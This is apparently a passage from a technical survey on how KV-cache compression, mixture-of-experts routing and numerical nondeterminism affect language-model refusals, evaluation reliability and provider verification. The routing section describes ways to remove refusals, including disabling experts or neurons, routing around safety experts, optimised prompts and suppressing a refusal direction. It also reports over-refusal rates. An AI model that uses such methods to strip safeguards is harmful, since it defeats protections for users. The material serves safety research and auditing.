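Rounding the cache to fewer bits can weaken refusals even when no tokens are dropped. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measured how many of the refusals eleven models gave with a 16-bit cache turned into compliance after rounding. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen enormously at 6 bits, so an ordinary quality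 check would have caught the problem.

An 8-bit cache can also weaken refusals. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, an 8-bit floating-point cache turned 30.3% of Qwen's refusals into compliance. Another 8-bit format, which uses one more bit for precision and one less for range, reduced this to 7.1%. In a simulation with 256 evenly spaced values, the figure was 0.2%.

Xu and colleagues attribute many of these failures to a few dimensions of the keys and values that vary far more than the rest. When all dimensions share one scale, these few make the rounding too coarse for the dimensions that matter for refusals, just as one large number does in a 4-bit block. Giving each group of 64 dimensions its own scale, or keeping the most sensitive layers in 16 bits, recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals, though the right fix depended on the model.

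### Searching for failures

Researchers can also search for inputs on which a compressed cache fails. Oj, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Loops*, automated this search:

1. A language model writes a program that generates long test prompts with known answers.
2. The target model answers them with the full cache and with the compressed one.
3. The language model reads the results and revises the program to widen the gap, while keeping full-cache accuracy high.

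One target of the search was FastKVZip, an eviction method that can shrink the cache to a quarter of its size with little loss on standard tests. The search produced prompts with a current ledger in the middle and an outdated one at the end, with every outdated entry labeled as such. When asked for values from the current ledger, the model scored 0.93 with the full cache and 0.35 with the compressed one. Such prompts are plausible because real documents often mix current and outdated records, but the 0.35 comes from a search for bad cases, so it doesn't estimate typical accuracy. Finding a gap of 0.5 between full-cache and compressed-cache scores cost about $0.20 on average with one of the cheaper language models.

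Oj and colleagues then had a coding agent repair another method, Compactor, on Qwen3-4B at fourfold compression. They searched for a new failure after the first repair and had the agent fix it too. The last column shows the average score on RULER, a standard set of long-context tests.

| Version | Record hidden among lookalikes | Lookup in several steps | RULER average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.881 |
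| Compactor | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.750 |
| After the first repair | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.768 |
| After the second repair | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.758 |

The first repair, which reserved space in the cache for every part of the text, fixed the failure involving hidden records but made the other failure worse. The RULER average moved by less than two points throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed both the failures and the repairs.

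### Why averages miss these failures

Standard tests contain few inputs like those the search found. Even when a benchmark contains failures, improvements elsewhere can cancel them out. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* that the ReFreeKV method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average over twelve tasks only from 32.1 to 32.0. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model's score fell from 82.1 to 71.9, and 20 of 100 requests lost more than ten points. A gain from 12.0 to 19.1 on a question-sorting task offset much of the TriviaQA drop.

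In long reasoning, eviction can also make a model loop until it reaches the length limit. Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EpiKV*, found that these loops accounted for most of the accuracy lost with the strongest earlier eviction method they tested. The answers that finished were wrong about as often as without eviction. An accuracy score counts the looping answers as ordinary errors.

Kang and colleagues propose to limit the share of requests that get much worse:

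P(score with full cache − score with reduced cache > 0.1) ≤ 0.05

An operator who tests 1,200 requests can accept at most 47 bad cases (3.9%) and still establish this with 95% confidence. SnapKV met the standard on LongBench while keeping 75% of the cache. On RULER with 32,000-token prompts, it failed even while keeping 80%, because 10.4% of requests lost more than ten points.

This limit still covers a mixture of tasks. Another method passed on RULER and had 3.5% bad cases in a fresh sample, but 29% on the task of finding the most common words. An operator who cares about secrecy or refusals therefore has to test them separately.

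### Models trained with compression

A model trained with compressed attention can learn to store information where later tokens can access it. How far it shares the failures caused by eviction also depends on its design. DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer makes a new selection of cache entries for each token, and unselected entries stay in the cache. The model can therefore skip a secrecy instruction while answering ordinary questions and still read it when a user asks for the prompt. This avoids the permanent loss that caused the leaks in Llama and Qwen, although the indexer could still fail to select the instruction.

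Merging, by contrast, happens before the model processes the user's question. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 20 of the 41 layers with long-range attention in DeepSeek-V4-Flash read a cache compressed 128 to 1. In those layers, the 40-token secrecy instruction from the example could share a single entry with the instruction that follows it. The other 21 layers keep finer detail, and the model may have learned to compensate during training.

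Recall may depend on where a record falls relative to the boundaries between merged chunks. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) tests for this side effect in the DeepSeek-V4 family with 2,048 prompts, each containing 16,000 key-value pairs, divided equally among eight positions relative to those boundaries. A test that averages over positions could hide such a weakness.

DeepSeek's own benchmarks are encouraging. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its base model performs on par with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro despite a much smaller cache. But the base model was also trained on more diverse data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. *DeepSeek-V3.2* comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, because sparse attention is its only architectural change from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, but DeepSeek introduced it through continued training, which also changed the weights.

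Other researchers have compressed these models further after training. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) includes a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that runs the indexer in only an eighth of the layers and reuses its selections in the others. The LongBench score fell from 0.449 to 0.448 and the RULER score from 0.975 to 0.968. These are again averages, and a different model lost more on a harder test. *SPIN* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on finding one of eight similar passages in texts of about 256,000 tokens. Excluding 40% of the cache blocks lowered the score from 74.7 to 63.8, and letting some randomly chosen blocks back in raised it to 73.3. Further pruning can therefore still harm a model that was trained with compression.

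Without any extra pruning, the score fell to 43.2 at a million tokens. Longer texts are harder for any model, and there is no uncompressed DeepSeek-V4 to compare it with, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from compression. No one appears to have published tests of prompt leakage or refusals for these models, and an auditor who ran them and found failures likewise couldn't tell whether compression had caused them.

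## Robustness tests: does routing make safety behaviour fragile?

In a dense model, the weights that make it refuse harmful requests run on every token, but in an MoE model they may sit in experts that the router doesn't select. If refusals depend on a few experts, altering those experts or routing tokens around them could remove the refusals and leave the model's other abilities intact. A jailbreak prompt might do this by accident, because rewording a request also changes its routing, and someone with access to the weights could do it on purpose. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that defeated an MoE model's safety training by disabling 1% to 5% of its neurons.

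Routing can make refusals fragile in this way only if the refusals depend on a few experts and the router can leave those experts out.

### Safety training that changes the route

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary safety training can go wrong in an MoE model. Such training adjusts all the weights until the model refuses a set of jailbreak prompts. It can do this by changing what the experts do, or by changing the router so that these prompts reach experts that already tend to refuse. If only the router changes, which the paper calls an alignment shortcut, the experts that produced the harmful answers stay the same, and a new jailbreak may reach them again.

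To look for it, they recorded which experts the original OLMoE used on jailbreak prompts, then forced the retrained models to use the same ones. The table gives the share of replies that a language model judged harmless. "Routing-aware" is their own training method.

| Jailbreak type | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | Routing-aware | Routing-aware, old routing |
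|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested fiction | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

The fully fine-tuned model lost 38 to 46 points under the old routing. It kept between a quarter and a half of its improvement over the original, so training had also changed the experts, but not enough to preserve the full improvement. Mixtral-8x7B dropped by a similar amount, about 40 points.

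The contrast with the routing-aware model is less striking than it looks, because the routing-aware method keeps routing close to the original, so restoring the old routing changes little. Forcing unfamiliar routing on the fully fine-tuned model may also itself cause some damage. A control with an equally large but arbitrary change in routing would show how much.

The routing-aware method starts from pairs of prompts, each a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that the model answers. It then alternates between two phases:

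1. **Experts.** For every expert, the method computes Δ = P(expert runs | jailbreak version) − P(expert runs | plain version). An expert that runs on 30% of the jailbreak versions and 12% of the plain ones has a Δ of 0.18. The 10% to 15% of experts in each layer with the highest Δ count as "safety-critical". With the router frozen, training teaches only these experts to refuse the jailbreak versions.
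2. **Router.** With the experts frozen, training adjusts the router until the jailbreak versions get nearly the same average expert probabilities as the plain ones.

The second phase is there because the first misses some experts, and because the router would otherwise send more and more harmless requests to the experts just trained to refuse.

After training on all three jailbreak types, OLMoE gave harmless replies 98% to 100% of the time, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate rose from under 10% to 100%. Scores on most general benchmarks moved by no more than four points. The main drawback was over-refusal. Qwen refused 24% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 5%, while full fine-tuning led to refusal rates of 50% to 97% on such requests. Attacks on OLMoE using prompts optimised to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning and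 85% against the original model.

Protection against unfamiliar attacks was inconsistent. Liang and colleagues report that it carries over between jailbreak types, but a Qwen model trained only against persuasion gave harmless replies to 0% and 6% of attacks of the other two types, about the same as before training. Against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns, 20% of OLMoE's replies were harmless, or about half with an extended version of the method.

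### What the controls establish

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the repair depended on the selected experts. Restoring the original weights in those experts lowered harmless replies from 100% to 31%, compared with 92% when the same number of random experts were restored. This difference was almost bound to happen, because the training had changed no other experts. Copying the repaired experts into the original model is a better test, and it raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%. A small set of experts can therefore provide most of a model's resistance to these jailbreaks, but this doesn't establish that the original model's refusals depended on the same experts.

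Differences in wording may also partly explain which experts were selected. Both prompts in a pair have the same intent but use different words. Between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of OLMoE's sixteen layers, and early routing tends to depend heavily on the token itself, as it does in gpt-oss-20b. When Liang and colleagues averaged Δ over all training batches before selecting experts, the top experts were spread almost evenly across the layers.

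Meng and colleagues instead put the safety training in the shared experts that many recent MoE models run on every token. In four such models, safety-relevant neurons were 63% to 89% as dense in the shared experts as in the routed ones. Training small add-ons to the shared experts, amounting to at most 0.25% of the model's parameters, cut attack success by up to 60% and lowered average capability scores by no more than 1.4%. Combined with a defence of the router, it brought attack success down to 4.8%. An attacker who can edit the weights can edit shared experts too, but can't avoid them just by changing the routing. The fragility hypothesis may therefore apply less to models with shared experts than to Mixtral or OLMoE, which have none.

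If the shortcut is common, freezing the router during fine-tuning should make models safer. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide some data on this in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, which benchmarks MoE design choices on reasoning, efficiency and safety. They fine-tuned OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B on general instructions with nine schedules, which froze the router, the experts or nothing in each half of training. They recommend training everything in the first half and freezing the router in the second. On OLMoE, this schedule gave the highest reasoning accuracy (65.35%, against 65.16% without freezing), the most even use of experts and, by their account, the least harmful output.

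The safety differences between freezing schedules are too small and inconsistent to be more than weak evidence. Compared with no freezing, the recommended schedule left OLMoE's harm score from one classifier unchanged at 0.57 on malicious prompts, raised it from 0.66 to 0.68 on a second set and lowered it from 0.675 to 0.60 on a third. The choice of model mattered much more, since DeepSeekMoE scored at or near zero on the same classifier under every schedule. Another column of the OLMoE results has identical values for two different prompt sets, which looks like a copying error. Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of experts and the use of shared experts in pretraining, but they compared those models only on reasoning and efficiency, so the benchmark can't be used to determine which MoE architecture is safest.

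### Does the router decide, or do the experts?

Several groups have looked for "safety experts" by comparing which experts run on harmful and harmless prompts, and have weakened refusals by switching some of them off. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of dedicated safety experts, arguing that routing follows the topic of a request and that the decision to refuse happens inside whichever experts the topic activates. They support this with three comparisons, each with a control. Divergence here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of routing weights, which is zero if they are identical.

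| Comparison | Top experts in common, out of 8 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing and complying with the same harmful request (three models) | 7.2–7.9 | 0.005–0.043 |
| Control: refusing different harmful requests | 5.3–6.7 | 0.031–0.349 |
| A coding task with and without an instruction to refuse | 7.0 | 0.010 |
| Control: coding and translation, both with that instruction | 2.9 | 0.338 |
| Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic | not given | 0.101 |
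| Control: different harmful requests | not given | 0.236 |

The first comparison is the most convincing, because the prompt is the same and only the reply differs. But the overlap counts the experts that dominate a whole passage, so it can miss a brief change at the few tokens where a refusal begins. The last comparison is the weakest, because it uses only seven handwritten pairs and some of the rewrites change the topic as well as the intent. Even so, the divergence within these pairs is more than 40% of the divergence between unrelated requests, so routing may well respond to intent to some degree.

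*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found the refusal direction in the residual streams of gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. Suppressing it made the models comply with 66% to 94% of harmful requests. A direction computed from the output of a single expert had 78% of that effect on average. This is only tentative evidence that refusal is concentrated in individual experts, because an expert computes its output from the residual stream and may be passing on a signal that arose elsewhere. When the single-expert direction had to come from the same layer and token position as the full method used, it had only 54% of the effect.

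Their results also cast doubt on the usual way of finding safety experts, which is to count how often experts run on harmful prompts. In gpt-oss-20b, experts that ran more often on these prompts were better sources of a refusal direction than random experts, but this was not true in the other two models. SAFEx, a 2025 study by Lai and colleagues, distinguishes experts that detect harmful requests from experts that produce the refusal. Counting may mostly find the detectors, which could explain why it didn't help in those two models.

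Some refusals may depend little on the experts. When the system prompt contained safety instructions, the effect of the directions taken from experts at the fixed position fell from 76% to 46% of the full method's. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusals based on system prompt instructions depend on attention layers, while refusals learned in training depend on experts. They did not test the attention layers separately.

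Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, found almost no overall difference in routing between the two kinds of prompt. Covering 80% of the routing took 176 of Mixtral's 256 experts on benign prompts and 174 on harmful ones, though each group had only ten prompts. Switching off five experts lowered refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100 in one experiment, and switching off a different five lowered them from 34 to 22 in another. The unaltered model's refusals differed by ten between the two experiments, so much of the apparent effect could be noise.

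Refusals can depend on a few experts even if the router chooses experts by topic. For example, a router could send chemistry questions to the chemistry experts, and a few of those experts could be responsible for refusing dangerous questions. The results of Liang and colleagues' routing-aware training fit this account. After training, the safety-critical experts still ran about 95% as often on jailbreak prompts as before, but the model now refused. If this account is right, safety training has to reach the experts for every dangerous topic, and auditors should look for topics it didn't cover.

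### The router as an alarm

The two views have different implications for monitoring a model through its router. If particular experts produce refusals and the router controls whether they run, an operator could flag any harmful request that bypasses them. If routing follows topic, the selected experts are nearly the same whether the model refuses or complies, so an operator can't use a log of them to tell that a jailbreak has worked.

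The router's scores for all the experts may reveal more than the list of selected experts. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on all these scores, taken at the last token of the prompt, to detect unsafe requests to two models that accept images. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the classifier cut the overall error rate (harmful requests answered plus harmless ones refused) from 33.6% to 4.4%. Pushing the same model's routing toward experts associated with refusal reduced the error rate only to 32.1% at best.

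This is consistent with the finding that topic dominates routing. If topic shifted the scores by about 1 in many different directions, while harmful intent always shifted them by 0.1 in the same direction, average divergence would mostly reflect topic, but a classifier could still learn the direction of harmful intent. The signal was also spread across many experts. A classifier that used eight random experts per layer wrongly flagged 10.7% of safe requests, compared with 8.5% for one that used the eight most informative experts.

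The router has no private information about safety. Its scores are r = P h, where h is the vector at the token and P is the router's matrix, so a classifier with weights w computes

w · r = w · (P h) = (Pᵀ w) · h

which is an ordinary linear probe on h, restricted to the directions that the router reads. A probe on the model's final hidden state did about as well, with an error of 5.3%. Developers can attach that kind of probe to a dense model too. The practical advantage of the router's scores is that the model has already computed them, in a compact form: the classifier for Qwen3-VL has only 6,145 parameters.

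The classifier works best on the kinds of unsafe request it was trained on. When Yang and colleagues left out training examples that combine an unsafe image with an innocent question, the share of such requests that got through rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, about the same as with no classifier. On two other benchmarks it caught every unsafe request, but these contain no safe requests, so they can't measure false alarms. The second model, Kimi-VL, refused 12% of safe requests with the classifier, up from 3% without it. Its score on an ordinary exam benchmark also fell from 43% to 37%, probably in part because the classifier blocked harmless questions. The classifier assesses only the request, so an operator can't use it to find out whether the model would have refused anyway.

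### Are dense models any sturdier?

None of the defence and measurement studies above includes a matched dense model, so they can't show that routing makes refusals more fragile. A few dimensions control much of the refusal behaviour in both dense and MoE models. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in dense models depends on a single direction, and suppressing it made the models comply with more than 75% of harmful requests, according to Marbut and colleagues. The 66% to 94% for MoE models is in the same range, although the models and prompts differ.

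Older theory gives a reason to expect MoE models to be more robust than dense models. Puigcerver and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, studied the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. In the most favourable case, a model with E experts can have a constant 1/√E times that of an equivalent dense model. With 16 experts, the constant would be a quarter of the dense model's. The benefit depends on how the router divides the data, because the output can jump where the router switches from one expert to another.

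Their experiments supported the more optimistic view. Small adversarial changes to inputs altered the routing considerably, yet the MoE models were no less robust than the dense ones, so a change of route is not in itself a failure. After both kinds of model were trained on adversarial examples, the MoE models were more robust. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also found that the weakness in image classifiers lay in the experts rather than the router. Under attack, the experts' accuracy fell below 4% on one dataset and below 30% on another. However, each of these experts was a complete image network, whereas the experts in a language model are small networks inside its layers.

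For language models, the closest comparison is *MoE-RBench* (2024). It reports that MoE models responded to harmful questions about as safely as dense models of similar size, and outperformed them by 2.41% on average under adversarial attack. The models in its safety tests, ModuleFormer and LlamaMoE, are early designs, and average accuracy under attack does not show whether a determined attacker can remove refusals. A brief search found no newer matched comparisons of language models.

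Comparing released models is a poor substitute for a controlled comparison, because MoE models differ so much from one another. With no attack and no system prompt, gpt-oss-20b complied with 10% of the harmful requests in Marbut and colleagues' test, Mixtral with 46% and OLMoE with 64%. Differences in safety training could easily hide an effect of architecture. A controlled comparison would also need to define a matching dense model. Qwen3-30B-A3B stores about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so a dense model could match it in either total size or compute per token. A fair test would include both dense models, give all three models the same safety training, and measure how much effort it takes to break each one's safety behaviour.

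## Repeated runs: does the tested model match the one people use?

Even a well-matched comparison of two models means little if the scores change when someone repeats the test. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the system always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should get the same answer every time. In practice the answers often vary, and both coarse number formats and expert routing make this worse.

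### Rounding, order and batch size

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, can represent 1.0 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0:

- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078.
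- 0.0016 + 1.0 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1.0 again.

In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), both orders give the same result.

A language model adds up thousands of products at every step, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core of the chip can add up all of one request's numbers. With a small batch, many cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. For example, a single core that adds 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in turn, rounding after each addition, gets 1.0. If one core takes the 1.0 and another adds the two small numbers first, the result is 1.0078.

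Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that generated text varies between repeated runs because the number of simultaneous requests to the server changes, which users can't control. For a given set of requests, the server's output is reproducible. The paper disputes the common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the variation arises because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip gave exactly the same result each time.

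To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birth date, but then 992 of the runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

### How a tiny difference grows

A rounding error changes the answer only if two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know". Once two runs differ by one token, every later token depends on a different text, so long answers can differ greatly.

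*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) confirmed that near-ties matter more than the size of the accumulated error. Du, Khan and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. In the 59 cases where the answers diverged, the median gap between the top two logits at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and in 30 of those cases the gap was exactly zero. In matched cases without divergence, the median gap was 5.9.

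*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that numerical noise mainly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The effect was similar in size across the four models tested and on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. An evaluator could therefore use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how easily noise could change an answer. All four models were dense, so the study doesn't show what routing adds to the noise.

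When two experts are nearly tied, a router can turn a small numerical difference into a larger one, because it may pick a different expert. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training language models, gives the example of a router that picks experts 2 and 7 when the model generates a token, but experts 2 and 8 when the training software processes the same token with the same weights.

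*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how often Qwen3-30B-A3B's choice of experts changes when a different program runs the model. One program generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems, and another then processed the same text. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer.

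The average divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. When Ma and colleagues made the second program reuse the experts chosen by the first, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075. Differences in expert choice accounted for nearly nine tenths of its extra divergence. But the study compares only one MoE model with one dense model, and two different programs probably disagree more than two runs on the same server.

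The indexer in DeepSeek's sparse attention also makes a top-k selection, so it could select different tokens between runs when scores are nearly tied. None of these studies measured that.

### Routing that depends on other requests

In some MoE systems, other users' requests can change a token's experts even without any rounding error. If too many tokens in a batch choose the same expert, the rest of the system has to wait for it. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes to cap the number of tokens per expert at

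C = γ N̄

where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a constant. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and runs eight for each token. A batch of 800 tokens then makes 6,400 assignments, an average of 100 per expert. With γ = 1.5, each expert accepts at most 150 tokens. If many users happen to ask about Python and 200 tokens choose the same expert, 50 of them have to do without it.

The system can drop the tokens that arrived last or random ones. In one variant, tokens can also use less busy experts on the same chip. *XShare* (2026) describes a more radical approach that chooses experts for the whole batch together instead of for each token separately.

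More precise arithmetic can't remove this dependence, because the system changes the routing deliberately. A prompt that an auditor tests on a quiet server may reach different experts when the service is busy. It is unclear how many commercial services use such limits.

### How much scores and answers vary

In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues published tests of four models on twelve setups, covering every combination of two chip types, two chip counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. All runs used temperature zero. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 easier problems). The last column is the standard deviation of an answer's length, averaged over the AIME problems.

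| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | Answer length in tokens (AIME, BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. On MATH500, the first model's answers diverged on over 90% of problems in BF16 but on only 2.2% in FP32. The 9-point spread, the largest in the table, partly reflects the small number of problems in AIME, each worth 3.3 points.

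Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware in September 2026. Between 49% and 100% of answers differed, depending on the model and the test. Most of the differences in code were harmless. On a set of programming problems, only 26% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers matched token for token, but 98% had the same outcome when the researchers ran the programs. But on mathematics problems, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

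Such changes can largely cancel out in a total score. If 190 of 1,000 answers change, and each change is equally likely to make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, the number of correct answers typically moves by about √190 ≈ 14, or 1.4 percentage points. A benchmark average can therefore be stable even though a single answer to a dangerous request is weak evidence of how the model will respond to it next time.

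### What this does to a three-point lead

Suppose model A is really three points better than model B, and numerical noise gives each score an independent standard deviation of s. The measured difference then has a standard deviation of √2 s. If the noise is roughly normal, the chance that B comes out ahead is

Φ(−3 / (√2 s))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to the BF16 results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as if both models were equally noisy. In the rows with several runs, Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random and averaged the scores.

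| Test | s | Chance that the worse model wins |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one run at temperature zero | 9.15 | 41% |
| AIME, average of 16 sampled runs | 1.72 | 11% |
| AIME, average of 64 sampled runs | 0.37 | under 1% |
| MATH500, one run at temperature zero | 1.04 | 2% |

A single AIME run is almost useless for telling these two models apart, while one run on a larger test is usually enough. The estimates of s are rough because they come from six or twelve setups, and they leave out variation from the choice of test problems. For a model that solves half of such problems, using 30 problems adds a further standard deviation of about 9 points, which repeated runs can't reduce. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single run at temperature zero.

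### Making the arithmetic reproducible

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Du and colleagues recompute only the final logits in FP32, and only when the top two are nearly tied. This raised the share of identical answers by 12 to 36 points in models that benefited and added less than 4% to running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more and almost disappeared when the whole model ran in 8 bits, so this method doesn't suit a busy low-precision service.

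Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, to add each request's numbers in the same order at any batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test on Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new kernels and 26 seconds with the standard software. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built a deterministic mode on this work. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that such kernels slow down every request, including those that don't need reproducible answers. They propose generating tokens quickly and verifying them afterwards.

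DeepSeek appears to have removed most of the slowdown. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model's kernels produce bit-for-bit the same output for a token regardless of its position in a batch. Attention kernels usually gain speed by splitting one long text among several of the chip's processors, but this changes the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote two kernels, one that keeps a text on a single processor and one that spreads it over several but adds in the same order. It calls the remaining overhead negligible. For matrix multiplication, it replaced NVIDIA's standard library with its own and reports equal or better speed in most major cases.

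DeepSeek did this mainly to debug training and to make the model behave identically in training and in use, but auditors benefit too. So a lab that designs its models for efficiency has also made reproducible evaluation easier. Batch invariance in DeepSeek's sense would also rule out capacity limits that make a token's experts depend on the rest of the batch.

The determinism guarantee holds only for the same software on the same kind of chip, so a host with different kernels can still get different answers. Determinism also doesn't make a score more accurate. A deterministic system would return the same AIME score every time, even if another chip would give a score nine points higher.

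### Checking which model a provider runs

A provider that changes the model can also blame the differences on numerical noise. If a customer's answers differ from the reference model's, the cause may be just rounding, or the provider may be running a cheaper 4-bit version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test to tell these apart.

Many serving programs sample a token by adding a random number gᵢ to each logit ℓᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, and picking the token with the highest total:

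score = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

The random numbers come from a seed. If the provider reveals the seed, a verifier with a trusted copy of the model can compute the same random numbers. The verifier then does the following:

1. It feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the trusted model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again.
2. At each position, it computes the scores and finds the token that it would have picked.
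3. It subtracts the score of the provider's token from that of its own. If the tokens match, the gap is zero.
4. It caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with runs known to be honest.

Suppose the verifier's scores are 2.2 for "have", 2.1 for "know" and −1.0 for "banana". Rounding could explain why the provider returned "know", which scores only 0.1 below "have", but it is a much less likely explanation for "banana", which scores 3.2 below. When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match exactly, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to avoid detection.

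The table shows how well the test worked on Qwen3-30B-A3B. An AUC of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the altered setup from an unaltered one, and 1 means it always can.

| Change by the provider | AUC, 300 tokens | AUC, 1,000 tokens | AUC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rounded to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache rounded to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

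In a second version of the test, the provider also sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations. This version detected the 4-bit model from two tokens.

The MoE model was harder to check than the two dense ones. When an honest provider ran the dense models with a different program, Hugging Face's library, even the 99th percentile of the gaps rounded to zero. For the MoE model it was 2.26, larger than the 1.35 for the 4-bit version. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline for this model because they considered the difference too large to be harmless noise. A verifier therefore has to decide which programs are acceptable before the test can identify a dishonest provider.

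DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. At temperature zero it doesn't need a seed, so anyone can already test a provider that serves an open-weight model. But a dishonest provider could run the full model only for requests at temperature zero. The method is also untested with speculative decoding.

### The same model on different hosts

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the temperature-zero version to test five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A large gap is therefore evidence that the setup is different, but not necessarily that the model is worse.

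Karvonen and colleagues also cite a finding by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, that some hosts' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of its reference version. A developer can also serve its own model incorrectly. Anthropic did so for several weeks when a bug stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens.

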